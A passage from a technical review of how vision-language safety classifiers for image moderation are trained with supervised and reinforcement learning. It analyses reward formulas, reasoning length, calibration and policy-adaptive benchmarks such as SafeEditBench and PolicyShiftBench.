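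Reasoning takes time and computation. The 7B version of GuardReasoner-VL generates 208 tokens per input on average, while a verdict alone takes only a few. At that rate, a platform that screens 10 million images a day would have to generate about 2.1 billion tokens daily, and it would get each verdict only after the reasoning was finished.

### Format checks

A program has to find a verdict before it can score it. Liu and colleagues require the judge to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its verdicts between another, and Yu and colleagues have a similar rule for ProGuard. Both rewards multiply everything else by a format score of 1 or 0, so an answer with the right verdict in the wrong place gets no credit. This makes sense because the software that acts on verdicts could not read that answer either.

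*Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) adds the parts of the reward together instead. Its judge decides whether a meme is hateful and explains why. The format is worth 0.5, the verdict 0.4, and the explanation's length and its similarity to a reference text 0.05 each. A wrong verdict in the right format therefore earns at least 0.5, which is the most that a right verdict in the wrong format can earn.

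The choice between multiplying and adding matters most early in training. Suppose every sampled verdict on an image is wrong. If the format check multiplies the reward, all the answers score 0, whatever their layout, and the judge learns nothing from them. Adding the format check instead gives well-formatted answers a higher score, so the judge still learns the layout. Once every answer follows the layout, the added term is the same for all of them and no longer affects the advantages.

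Multiplying therefore suits a judge that already follows the layout most of the time, which is one reason to begin with SFT. When Kmainasi and colleagues skipped SFT, their judge was 76.8% accurate, compared with 80.4% to 81.2% when SFT came first. They attribute the difference to how hard it is to learn the layout and the task together. But ProGuard was trained with a multiplying check and no SFT, so a capable starting model can evidently learn the layout without SFT.

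Neither kind of format check assesses what the judge writes between the reasoning tags.

### GuardReasoner-VL's reward for longer reasoning

Liu and colleagues combine their correctness score with the length of the reasoning. If $s$ is the correctness score (1 for two right verdicts, 0.5 for one, and 0 for none or for a broken format), $l$ is the length of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1, and $b$ is a cut-off, the reward is

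$$r = \frac{-1 + s}{\min(l, b)^2}.$$

A fully correct answer scores 0 at any length. Any other answer gets a negative score that rises toward zero as the reasoning gets longer, up to length $b$. This is meant to make the judge reason longer about inputs it gets wrong.

The main model uses $b = 1$, so the cut-off never applies. GuardReasoner-VL-Eco, a version that produces shorter reasoning, uses $b = 1/6$. The table applies the published formula to a hypothetical group of four answers, two fully correct and two with one wrong verdict each.

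| Answer | Length | Reward, b = 1 | Advantage, b = 1 | Reward, b = 1/6 | Advantage, b = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | any | 0 | +0.70 | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | any | 0 | +0.70 | 0 | +1 |
| Half correct | 0.2 | −12.5 | −1.71 | −18 | −1 |
| Half correct | 0.5 | −2 | +0.31 | −18 | −1 |

With $b = 1$, the longer half-correct answer has a positive advantage because the short answer's very low score pulls the group's mean down to −3.6. Training therefore makes the longer answer more likely, even though one of its verdicts is wrong. If the short answer's length were 0.05 instead of 0.2, its reward would be −200. The longer half-correct answer's advantage would then be +0.56, almost as much as the +0.59 for each correct answer.

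The formula can also give a worse answer a higher reward. An answer with both verdicts wrong scores $-1/l^2$ and an answer with one wrong scores $-0.5/l^2$, so the first scores higher if its reasoning is more than 41% longer. When every answer in a group contains the same number of mistakes, length alone decides which ones training reinforces. Rewarding only label matches would give no training signal for such a group, but using length as the signal relies on the assumption that writing more will eventually lead to the right verdict.

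Such groups are probably common, at least early in training, because Liu and colleagues selected inputs that the judge had failed four times in a row. Their training curves show the 7B model's answers getting longer as its reward rises, as the formula predicts.

The judge's F1 score was lower without the length term, so the term helped despite the formula's faults. The benefit of longer reasoning may outweigh the harm of occasionally reinforcing a mistake. Each group also has 16 answers, so a single very short answer distorts the mean less than it would in a group of four.

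### What the Eco version loses

With $b = 1/6$, both half-correct answers in the example are past the cut-off, so their lengths no longer affect the reward. The Eco version's reward still penalises mistakes more heavily when the reasoning is very short. It never favours brevity itself, but it stops favouring extra length much earlier.

| Model | Output tokens | F1, both tasks | F1, images alone |
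|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 213 | 77.7 | 70.9 |
| Eco 3B | 187 | 77.3 | 66.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 208 | 78.3 | 70.8 |
| Eco 7B | 180 | 77.2 | 64.8 |

Liu and colleagues describe the two versions as comparable, with a loss of 1% to 2% in F1, but that average includes many text tests, where the loss is negligible. On images without text, the Eco version loses 4 points at 3B and 6 points at 7B, which is a large loss for saving about 13% of the tokens. For an image platform, these results matter more than the average. The loss is larger on images possibly because the judge has to describe a picture before it can assess it, whereas a text is already in words.

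### Penalising length only when the verdicts are right

*GuardReasoner-Omni* presents a later judge for text, images, video and audio, also trained by SFT and then GRPO. Its reward penalises long answers, but only if both verdicts are correct:

$$R = I_{\text{format}} \times (R_{\text{acc}} - R_{\text{con}}),$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how many verdicts are right. For a fully correct answer of $L$ tokens, the penalty is

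$$R_{\text{con}} = 0.4 \tanh\left(\frac{\max(0,\ L - 250)}{250}\right),$$

and for all other answers it is zero. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty can never exceed 0.4. A fully correct answer scores 1 at up to 250 tokens, 0.82 at 375, 0.70 at 500, and just over 0.6 if it is extremely long. An answer with one wrong verdict scores at most 0.5. Under this reward, a mistake can never outscore a correct answer.

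GRPO can turn this small penalty into a strong one. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct, three of them under 250 tokens and one at 260. The long one scores 0.984 and the others 1. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the long answer gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a single wrong verdict would get among three right ones. When the verdicts differ, length has much less influence. The pressure to be brief therefore grows as more groups become fully correct during training.

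*GuardReasoner-Omni* compares GRPO with and without this penalty. Without it, answers averaged about 280 tokens, the same as after SFT. The penalty cut the average by 37%, to 177 tokens. It did not lower F1 on users' requests (86.2 with and without it at 3B, 86.4 with it and 86.1 without it at 7B). F1 on responses rose by 1.3 points at 3B and fell by 0.2 at 7B. These F1 scores are averages over all four media, so there could still be a loss on images like the one in GuardReasoner-VL-Eco.

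### GuardReasoner-Omni on images

On users' requests involving images, *GuardReasoner-Omni* reports an average F1 of 92.4 for its 7B judge and 76.1 for GuardReasoner-VL. The size of the lead varies widely between individual tests.

| Test | Inputs | GuardReasoner-VL 7B | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (images) | 570 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| UnsafeBench (images) | 2,037 | 76.0 | 81.7 |
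| VLGuard (images) | 1,000 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| HoliSafe (images with text) | 4,031 | 74.4 | 92.6 |
| SPA-VL (images with text) | 7,000 | 77.4 | 99.6 |

The average weights each test by its size, so SPA-VL makes up nearly half of it. GuardReasoner-Omni trained on data from SPA-VL, and its score of 99.6 there suggests that it learned some regularity of that dataset, since safety labels are rarely consistent enough for near-perfect agreement. On the three image-only tests, weighted the same way, GuardReasoner-Omni averages 78.2 and GuardReasoner-VL averages 75.6, a lead of 2.6 points instead of 16. The two judges also differ in their underlying models and training data, so even this smaller lead is weak evidence about the effect of the length penalty.

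### The starting model also sets the length

ProGuard's reward has no length term, yet its reasoning is much shorter than that of either GuardReasoner judge. Yu and colleagues trained three versions from different starting points, all derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| The ordinary model | 52 |
| VLAA-Thinker, a version already trained to reason | 66 |
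| The ordinary model after SFT on 2,000 reasoning examples from GPT-4o | 114 |

None of the three versions was consistently the most accurate across five tasks. The version that learned from GPT-4o's reasoning wrote more than twice as much as the ordinary one, but with no clear benefit.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces. If long and short reasoning are right equally often, a label-match reward favours neither, and the judge's reasoning stays roughly as long as it was at the start. This is consistent with GuardReasoner-Omni, which stayed at 280 tokens under GRPO without the penalty. A developer who wants short reasoning may therefore do better to start with short examples, or with none, than to correct the length later through the reward.

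### Does reasoning improve the verdict?

GuardReasoner-VL gained from written reasoning during SFT, but NVIDIA's Nemotron judge did not reliably gain.

Kmainasi and colleagues tested six general models on the Hateful Memes benchmark, with and without reasoning before the verdict. The benchmark's creators chose memes for which neither the picture nor the caption is enough by itself to judge the meme, which should favour a judge that can work out how the two combine. The test set has 1,250 harmless memes and 750 hateful ones.

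| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Macro-F1, direct | Macro-F1, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 65.6 | 70.2 | 65.2 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 70.0 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 63.0 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.2 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 77.0 | 75.4 | 58.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 64.2 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 59.2 |

Accuracy rose most for the model that its developers had trained to reason. The figures for Llama-4-Scout cannot be right for this test set, because combined with its weighted F1 of 0.71 they imply an F1 above 1 on the harmless memes. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all five of the other models and accuracy for four of them.

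Kmainasi and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from catching hateful memes that the models had missed when answering directly. Some of it may have come from the models flagging more memes overall. Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy fell while its macro-F1 rose, as one would expect if reasoning made it label more memes hateful, both correctly and incorrectly.

They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking as a judge. Adding GPT-4.1's reasoning to the SFT data raised accuracy from 78.1% to 79.2%, although that version also received three more passes of training. After GRPO, the two versions scored 81.2% and 81.1%, so the added reasoning made almost no lasting difference. Both versions could reason before answering because the underlying model had already learned to, so the experiment tests whether teaching a particular style of reasoning helps, not whether reasoning itself does.

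The reasoning of the version that had copied GPT-4.1 also became much shorter during GRPO. Kmainasi and colleagues call this a collapse and suggest rewarding a target length for the reasoning. Their existing length term applies only to the explanation after the verdict, and is highest at about 100 words. But accuracy rose two points while the reasoning shrank, which suggests much of the copied text was unnecessary for the verdict.

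Reasoning can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict. *ExPO-HM* (2025), another study of hateful memes, gives the example of a meme captioned "potato is my favorite color of the alphabet", which is labelled hateful. A judge trained with GRPO explained the caption as a harmless pun on the letter P, did not mention the picture, and called the meme benign. *ExPO-HM* reports that judges that explain before deciding do worse on hateful memes than simple SFT baselines, and that GRPO does not close the gap. It attributes this partly to the models overlooking details that matter under the content policy, such as whom a meme attacks and how.

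GuardReasoner-VL, GuardReasoner-Omni and ProGuard do not report training the same judge with reinforcement learning both with reasoning and with the verdict alone, so how much their judges gain from reasoning under reinforcement learning is unknown. *To Think or Not to Think* makes this comparison for general image classification. When it trains the model to answer without reasoning, the reward only checks whether the answer equals the label.

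### Recall when false alarms must be rare

F1 and accuracy measure a judge at one threshold, usually the one where it flags anything it considers more likely unsafe than safe. A platform that can tolerate very few false alarms needs a stricter threshold, where reasoning can make the judge worse. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) studied this only in judges of text, but one of them was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the reasoning data for an earlier, text-only version of GuardReasoner.

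They computed each judge's score from the probabilities it gave to "safe" and "unsafe" at the point where it would state its verdict, either immediately or after reasoning. They then raised the threshold until the judge flagged at most 1% of safe inputs. The fine-tuned judge caught 40.0% of unsafe inputs when it answered directly and only 13.8% when it reasoned first, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy.

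If these rates held for 10,000 uploads, 500 of them unsafe, each version would flag about 95 harmless uploads. The direct version would catch 200 unsafe uploads and the reasoning version 69. At the ordinary threshold, the reasoning version would catch about 385 unsafe uploads but also flag about 1,450 harmless ones.

Chegini and colleagues traced the problem to overconfidence. They interrupted the reasoning after each token and measured the probability the judge assigned to "unsafe". In one false alarm, the probability for a safe input rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. The average over many false alarms rose in the same way. After reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Many wrong verdicts therefore looked as certain as correct ones, and no threshold could separate them. The direct answers had more moderate scores, which left room to adjust the threshold.

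The same problem probably affects image judges. A label-match reward could make it worse, because that reward also pushes the verdict's probability toward 0 or 1. Measuring only F1 would not reveal the problem.

Asking a judge to state its confidence as a number does not solve the problem. Chegini and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, caught 15.5% of unsafe inputs at the 1% limit when it reasoned first and was scored by its stated confidence, and 16.8% when it was scored by token probabilities instead. When it answered directly, without reasoning, and was scored by token probabilities, it caught 30.6%. Models also tend to state only a few distinct values, so the threshold cannot be finely adjusted.

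Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain helped more. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, this instruction raised QwQ-32B's recall after reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, although direct answers were still better overall.

Averaging the scores from a direct answer and a reasoned one worked best. On a set of COVID-19 questions, where the task was to detect answers that the source text did not support, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of the unsupported answers when it answered directly, 70.6% after reasoning and 79.2% with the averaged score. Chegini and colleagues demonstrated averaging on fact-checking tasks, so its value for safety verdicts is still untested. Trying it on an image judge that already reasons would take little extra compute, because the direct score needs only one more pass over the input and no additional written reasoning.

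## Rewarding verdicts that follow a written policy

An image's label should depend on the content policy as well as the image, but under a label-match reward it depends only on the image. A photograph of a surgical wound may be acceptable on a site for medical students and unacceptable on one for children. Let $y(x, c)$ be the label of image $x$ under content policy $c$. The judge then receives a reward only if its verdict matches $y(x, c)$, where $c$ is the policy in its prompt.

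*SafeVision* (2025) claims that its judge can apply new harm categories that appear only in the prompt, which reduces the need for retraining. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), Piao, Yan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning teaches this ability better than SFT. To support this, they trained a judge called SafeGuard-VL and built a test called SafeEditBench.

### One image under five content policies

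SafeEditBench applies five content policies, from L1 (the loosest) to L5 (the strictest), to the same images. Google's Gemini wrote all five, and the supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* prints them in full.

L5 reads like the law of an imaginary theocracy. It forbids any picture of a kiss or physical intimacy, so a photograph of a couple embracing is unsafe. L1 allows speech that people find hateful or shocking, so a picture of self-harm is safe. L2 has no rule about sex, so it allows a sexually suggestive picture that L3 forbids. A judge that relies on common ideas of harm will get only the L3 case right.

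Piao and colleagues describe L3 and L4 as close to mainstream norms. That description fits L3, which covers pornography, incitement, false medical claims and harassment. L4 also forbids health information that a "State Health Directorate" has not approved, and pictures that flaunt personal wealth, so it is further from an ordinary platform's rules than they suggest.

### How SafeGuard-VL learns

SafeGuard-VL starts from the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL and goes through two stages of training.

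**Describing unsafe content.** The first stage is SFT on captions of about 100,000 internet images with sexual, violent, illegal or other unsafe content. The captions include no verdicts. Qwen2.5-VL first captions each image, usually leaving out the explicit details. Gemma 27B, a more permissive model, then rewrites the caption to add them. Piao and colleagues want the rewrite to keep the original sentences and add only what is missing, so that the target stays close to what Qwen2.5-VL would have written.

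They instead prompted Gemma to list every harmful point in the image and delete details unrelated to those points. Captions like these could teach the model to overlook ordinary surroundings, which often determine whether a content policy allows an image. L2, for example, permits a Nazi flag in a museum.

The second stage uses GRPO on LlavaGuard's training data, in which each example combines an image, a content policy and a label. The reward depends on whether the judge's verdict matches the label. Piao and colleagues hope that this will make the judge reason about the rules in the prompt, but the reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound.

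### What each stage added

Piao and colleagues compared SafeGuard-VL with QwenGuard-7B on UnsafeBench, with OpenAI's content policy in the prompt. QwenGuard-7B was trained on LlavaGuard's data by SFT. These are the F1 scores overall and for some of the nine categories tested.

| | Untrained | QwenGuard-7B | SafeGuard-VL, SFT only | SafeGuard-VL, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 41.7 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
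| Hate | 24.5 | 26.3 | 33.8 | 50.6 |
| Spam | 23.0 | 3.7 | 53.1 | 63.3 |
| Self-harm | 55.3 | 59.6 | 45.4 | 55.2 |
| Political | 23.3 | 12.2 | 76.5 | 74.9 |
| Illegal activity | 37.5 | 25.2 | 72.9 | 62.0 |

The first stage accounts for 25 of the 30 points gained, although it involved no verdicts or content policy. Restoring the suppressed details was important, because SFT without that step reached only 53.2. This fits Qu and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-7B often described the ordinary parts of a scene and missed the offensive one.

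Reinforcement learning raised the overall score by 5 points but lowered the score on illegal activity by 11. LlavaGuard's labels may be the reason, since QwenGuard-7B was trained on the same labels and also scored 12 points below the untrained model in that category. Those labels seem to mark many pictures of weapons as safe. When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, it assigned about 36,000 images to its weapons and drugs category but classified only about 11,000 of them as unsafe. If UnsafeBench's annotators were stricter, training on LlavaGuard's labels would lower the score.

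### The case for reinforcement learning

Piao and colleagues argue that SFT fits a judge to the particular questions and answers in its training data, including the wording of the rules and the style of the replies, so much of what it learned no longer applies when the rules change. They add that training a model to copy text unlike its own can damage its existing knowledge. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, so it should preserve more of the model's existing abilities, including the ability to follow instructions, which a judge needs to apply a content policy from the prompt.

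To test this, they trained a version of SafeGuard-VL with reinforcement learning alone, on the same data as QwenGuard-7B. This is their fairest comparison of the two methods.

| Test | Untrained | QwenGuard-7B (SFT) | SafeGuard-VL (reinforcement learning only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's own test | 57.1 | 84.6 | 71.8 |
| UnsafeBench | 41.7 | 43.6 | 62.4 |
| SafeEditBench | 48.7 | 32.8 | 45.6 |
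| General ability (four benchmarks) | 56.9 | 36.0 | 57.0 |

SFT did much better than reinforcement learning on LlavaGuard's test, which uses the same kind of rules and labels as the training data, but much worse on all the other tests. On SafeEditBench, reinforcement learning still scored 3 points below the untrained model. It harmed the ability to apply unfamiliar rules less than SFT did, but did not improve it. The full two-stage judge has no published score on SafeEditBench.

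The results on general ability support the claim that models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning than with SFT, though QwenGuard-7B makes the damage from SFT look greater than it has to be. When asked how many cars were approaching in a street scene, QwenGuard wrote a safety assessment instead of choosing an answer. It scored 12% on BLINK, a multiple-choice test of visual perception, which is worse than guessing. Much of its apparent loss of knowledge therefore probably comes from a tendency to reply in one fixed format.

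SafeGuard-VL's first stage was also SFT, on roughly 20 times as many images, but it lowered general ability only from 56.9 to 53.4. After reinforcement learning, the score was 53.1. Targets close to the model's usual writing evidently do much less damage, as expected from the argument about the model's own samples. SFT can use such targets too.

### How SafeEditBench works

SafeEditBench starts from unsafe images in LlavaGuard's test set. Nano Banana, Google's image editor, changes only the offending part of each image. It might, for example, turn a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then label both versions under each of the five content policies. A judge that reacts to the general look of a scene will give both versions the same verdict, so it will get one wrong whenever their labels differ.

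The scores below are F1 on the unsafe class, except under L1, where Piao and colleagues use accuracy because no test image breaks L1's rules and F1 would be meaningless.

| Judge | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 |
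| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 44.1 | 20.3 | 35.2 | 70.4 | 64.7 |
| The same, trained on edited images | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 |

Piao and colleagues' overall scores differ from the simple averages of these columns, but the five judges rank in the same order on both.

Under L1, QwenGuard-7B flagged 84% of the images that the rules allow. LlavaGuard-7B was also trained with SFT on LlavaGuard's data, but it started from a different model, and its overall score of 44.2 is close to the 45.6 of the judge trained with reinforcement learning. QwenGuard's poor result may therefore be weak evidence about SFT in general.

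A judge can also score well at both ends of the scale without reading the rules. Always answering "safe" gives a perfect score under L1. Under L5, 59% of the images are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.74 (recall 1, precision 0.59), which is higher than any score in the last column. GLM-4V-9B, a general model, flagged every image under L1 and had the best L5 score in the main comparison, 73.4.

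The test is also very small. Piao and colleagues mention 128 images in one place and 62 pairs in another, but all their accuracy scores under L1 are whole multiples of 1/118, which implies 118 images, or 59 pairs. At that size, the untrained model and the version trained with reinforcement learning differ by only four images under L1, which could easily be due to chance. QwenGuard-7B gets 33 fewer images right than the trained version, which is too many to dismiss as chance.

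Nano Banana refuses to create explicit harmful content, so its edits only make images safer. A judge may therefore also learn to treat any visible traces of editing as a sign of safety. This matters most for the last row of the table, because that version was trained on images edited the same way. Those images raised its overall score by about 4 points, but it finished less than 1 point above the untrained model.

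### Training under one content policy at a time

In another experiment, Piao and colleagues trained each judge under one level and tested it under all five. The table compares each judge's score under the level it was trained under with its average score under the other four.

| Trained under | Same level: untrained | SFT | RL | Other levels: untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 47.5 | 100 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 0 | 48.1 |
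| L4 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 43.7 |
| L5 | 70.3 | 84.4 | 72.9 | 44.1 | 43.5 | 42.6 |

The L1 row may be weaker evidence for reinforcement learning (RL in the table) than it looks. Every label under L1 is "safe", so the judge trained with SFT learned to answer "safe" whatever the rules were. The judge trained with reinforcement learning did not, but it still flagged half the images under the rules it had trained on. It may have generalised well only because training had changed it so little. GRPO would explain the small change, because images that the judge flags in every sampled answer have no effect on training.

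In the other two rows, SFT did slightly better than reinforcement learning under unfamiliar rules, though the differences are too small to mean much. Under L5, SFT also learned the training rules far better. Except in the extreme case of L1, this experiment gives no evidence that reinforcement learning transfers better to new content policies.

### How varied the training rules were

A reward based on the label $y(x, c)$ teaches a judge to read the policy $c$ only if the label changes with the policy. Suppose an image $x$ appears in training under several policies and is unsafe under a share $p$ of them. A judge that ignores the policy can earn an average reward of at most $\max(p, 1-p)$ on that image. If the label never changes, this maximum is 1, so the judge gains nothing by reading the policy. If the image is unsafe under half of the policies, the maximum is 0.5.

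About 41% of the examples in LlavaGuard's dataset use altered rules, but the alterations are narrow. Helff and colleagues took nine fixed categories and declared some of them "non-violating". The label changes from unsafe to safe if the exemption covers the category that the image violates, and stays the same if it covers only unrelated categories, of which there are at most three. A judge can get all of these examples right by identifying the category and checking whether the prompt exempts it. No altered rule makes a harmless picture unsafe, so training on this data does not prepare a judge for L5's ban on embraces.

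SFT can also teach this narrow skill. Based on the scores that Helff and colleagues report, LlavaGuard-7B must have answered about 89% of the exempted cases correctly, but it flagged half of the SafeEditBench images under L1. It had learned to apply exemptions written in a familiar form, and this skill did not carry over to rules written differently.

The descriptions of SafeGuard-VL's training data conflict. The supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* mentions training under five distinct content policies, but also states that the judge never saw the L1 to L5 categories and definitions during training. A model card hosted by FriendliAI describes the version trained only with reinforcement learning as "trained on one policy", which is roughly accurate if the nine categories and their exemptions count as a single policy.

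### A test that requires the verdict to change

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this version of SafeGuard-VL. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 cases built from 265 images, so each image appears under seven or eight sets of rules on average. The rules imitate those of real settings such as social media, journalism, medical education and services for families.

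Three vision-language models recorded visible facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting. A program took the majority answer on each fact and applied the rules to those answers to assign a label. The same picture could therefore get different labels only if the rules differed. People who judged the cases without seeing the labels agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time.

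Besides F1, Song and colleagues report a Policy Shift Score (PSS), which uses pairs of cases with the same image and type of risk but opposite labels. The judge gets credit only if it labels both cases correctly. A judge that ignores the rules scores 0, and one that tossed a coin for each case would score about 25.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
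| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 53.4 | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 47.2 | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Compared with the untrained model, SafeGuard-VL's F1 is 30 points higher, its accuracy is about the same and its PSS is slightly lower. Reinforcement learning made the judge flag more images, but the extra flags were wrong about as often as they were right, and the judge still rarely changed its verdict when the rules changed. Flagging more images could also explain part of its gain on UnsafeBench, where the rules stay the same. QwenGuard-7B has a higher PSS, but both judges did worse than a coin toss, so neither result is evidence for the judge's training method.

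Song and colleagues also measured an F1 of 38.9 for GuardReasoner-VL-7B on UnsafeBench, about half the 76.0 that *GuardReasoner-Omni* reports for the same judge on a test set of the same size. The two evaluations probably used different prompts. If so, changing the instructions can matter more than changing the training method.

### Training on matched pairs

PolicyShiftGuard-7B, the last judge in the table, starts from the same model as SafeGuard-VL but uses only supervised training. Its first stage trains it to apply varied rules, with their order and labels shuffled. The second uses matched pairs, in which the same image appears once under rules that block it and once under rules that allow it. Along with the usual loss on the correct answer, Song and colleagues add

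$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\ m - [\,s(\text{unsafe} \mid x, c_{\text{block}}) - s(\text{unsafe} \mid x, c_{\text{allow}})\,]\big),$$

where $s$ is the score that the judge gives to "unsafe" and $m$ is the gap that training demands. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and the judge scores an image 0.8 under the blocking rules and 0.7 under the allowing ones. The gap is only 0.1, so the loss is 0.4. The judge cannot reduce this loss by becoming stricter or more lenient in general, since that would move both scores together. It has to respond to the difference between the rules.

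The 7B judge's average F1 was 72.9 after the first stage. Further training on the second-stage data raised it to 76.9 with the pair loss but lowered it to 59.2 without the pair loss. The second stage raised PSS from 57.5 to 70.4 under unfamiliar rules but lowered it from 83.1 to 73.8 under familiar ones.

These results come from the team's own benchmark, whose rules follow the same format as the training rules. SafeEditBench is a better check because other researchers built it. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7 on it, 13 points above the untrained model and 16 above SafeGuard-VL. Even with so few images, this gain is more convincing than that of any version of SafeGuard-VL.

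Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, on a version of the judge that writes out its reasoning. This raised its average F1 only from 64.0 to 64.6, far below the 76.9 of the version that answers immediately. They conclude that reasoning and reinforcement learning are less effective for this task, but the gap existed before reinforcement learning began. The reasoning version's PSS was about 52, compared with 4 for SafeGuard-VL. The two projects differ in other ways too, but the variety of the training rules seems to matter more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

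Training on varied policies also has limits. *UniGuard* (2026) added written content policies to the training of a small judge. The judge's score rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on PolicyGuardBench, whose training set had supplied those policies, but the gains on two other benchmarks were minor. The paper did not test the judge on images.

Reinforcement learning could use matched pairs too. In standard GRPO, every answer in a group responds to the same image under the same content policy, so the advantages never compare verdicts across content policies. A developer could instead sample a verdict on the same image under each of two opposing content policies and give a reward of 1 only if both verdicts were right. A judge that ignored the content policies and flagged the image with probability $s$ would then receive an average reward of $s(1-s)$, which is at most 0.25, while a judge that applied them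 correctly would receive 1. A judge that rarely changed its verdict between content policies would seldom receive any reward at first, so it would probably need supervised training on varied content policies before GRPO.

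## Rewarding the right harm category, including unlisted ones

Most content policies divide prohibited content into categories such as violence, fraud and self-harm, and a reward can depend on whether the judge picked the right one. Platforms need the category because they respond to harms differently. An image that suggests self-harm may call for a message about support services, while an advertisement for counterfeit money only needs to be removed.

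A correct category is also harder to guess than a correct verdict. On balanced data, a guessed verdict is right half the time, while a guess among 11 equally common categories is right 9% of the time. Suppose a judge recognises the harm in 60% of unsafe images and guesses on the rest. If the reward checks only the verdict, a quarter of the rewarded answers on unsafe images will be lucky guesses. If the reward also requires the right category, that share falls to about 3%.

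Rewarding the right category also lets GRPO learn from more groups. As calculated earlier, a judge that is right 95% of the time learns nothing from 44% of groups of 16 verdicts, because all 16 are right. If only 76% of its answers have both the right verdict and the right category, all 16 will be right in about 1% of groups.

### ProGuard's training data

Yu and colleagues trained their judge, ProGuard, by reinforcement learning without SFT, and built its reward around this idea. They defined 11 harm categories with 28 subcategories and gathered about 87,000 examples from ten datasets: 29,070 texts, 30,000 texts with an image and 27,954 images alone. The examples already had safe or unsafe labels. Three open models each chose a category for every unsafe example, and Yu and colleagues kept the label if at least two agreed, which happened about 93% of the time. On images, the models' agreement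 (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.68, close to the 0.70 that UnsafeBench's human annotators reached on the simpler question of whether an image was safe. In a sample of 300 examples, people agreed with the majority label more than 90% of the time.

The equal split between media seems to matter. Yu and colleagues also trained judges on four smaller sets of 60,000 examples. One set was balanced, and each of the other three had only 10,000 examples of one medium. The judge trained on the set with only 10,000 images failed almost completely at telling whether images were safe.

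Among the examples that pair text with an image, the unsafe ones come from BeaverTails-V, in which every request is unsafe, and the safe ones come from a general dataset for pretraining vision-language models. A judge could therefore learn to separate the two by style, and the examples would include few harmless questions about worrying pictures. One of ProGuard's published answers suggests that this affected its judgments. A user shares a photograph of dogs and asks what unethical confinement practices a rusty cage in it might imply. ProGuard labels the request unsafe, saying the subject could distress a sensitive viewer, although the question shows concern for the animals.

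### Category lists with gaps

ProGuard reads its category list from the prompt, and Yu and colleagues altered the list for each training example. They shuffled the numbers, so that "C5" might mean hacking in one prompt and financial crime in the next. They sometimes flattened the list to its top level, and they removed categories at random. The judge had to give the true category's number if it was still on the list, and otherwise recognise that it was missing and propose a name of about four words.

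Shuffling the list forces the judge to read it, because a memorised number would usually be wrong. Removing categories is meant to prepare the judge for harms that nobody has listed yet, but it does so imperfectly. "Animal Abuse", for instance, is missing from some prompts but defined in others, so a judge can learn the name from the prompts that include it and repeat it when it is missing. Noticing that a known category is missing and recalling its name is easier than describing a harm that appears nowhere in training.

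### The reward

The full reward is

$$r = I_{\text{format}} \times (r_{\text{request}} + r_{\text{response}} + r_{\text{category}}).$$

Each correct verdict earns 1 point, and an answer in the wrong format earns nothing. The category term is zero for safe content. For unsafe content, the judge earns 0.5 for correctly identifying whether the harm category is on the list, and up to 0.5 more for giving the correct category number or, if the category is unlisted, a good new name.

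An image on its own has only one verdict, so the most an answer can earn is 2. For an unsafe image, the possible totals are:

| Judge's answer | True category listed | True category missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, correct number | 2 | not possible |
| Unsafe, wrong number | 1.5 | 1 |
| Unsafe, new name | 1 | 1.5 to 2 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 |

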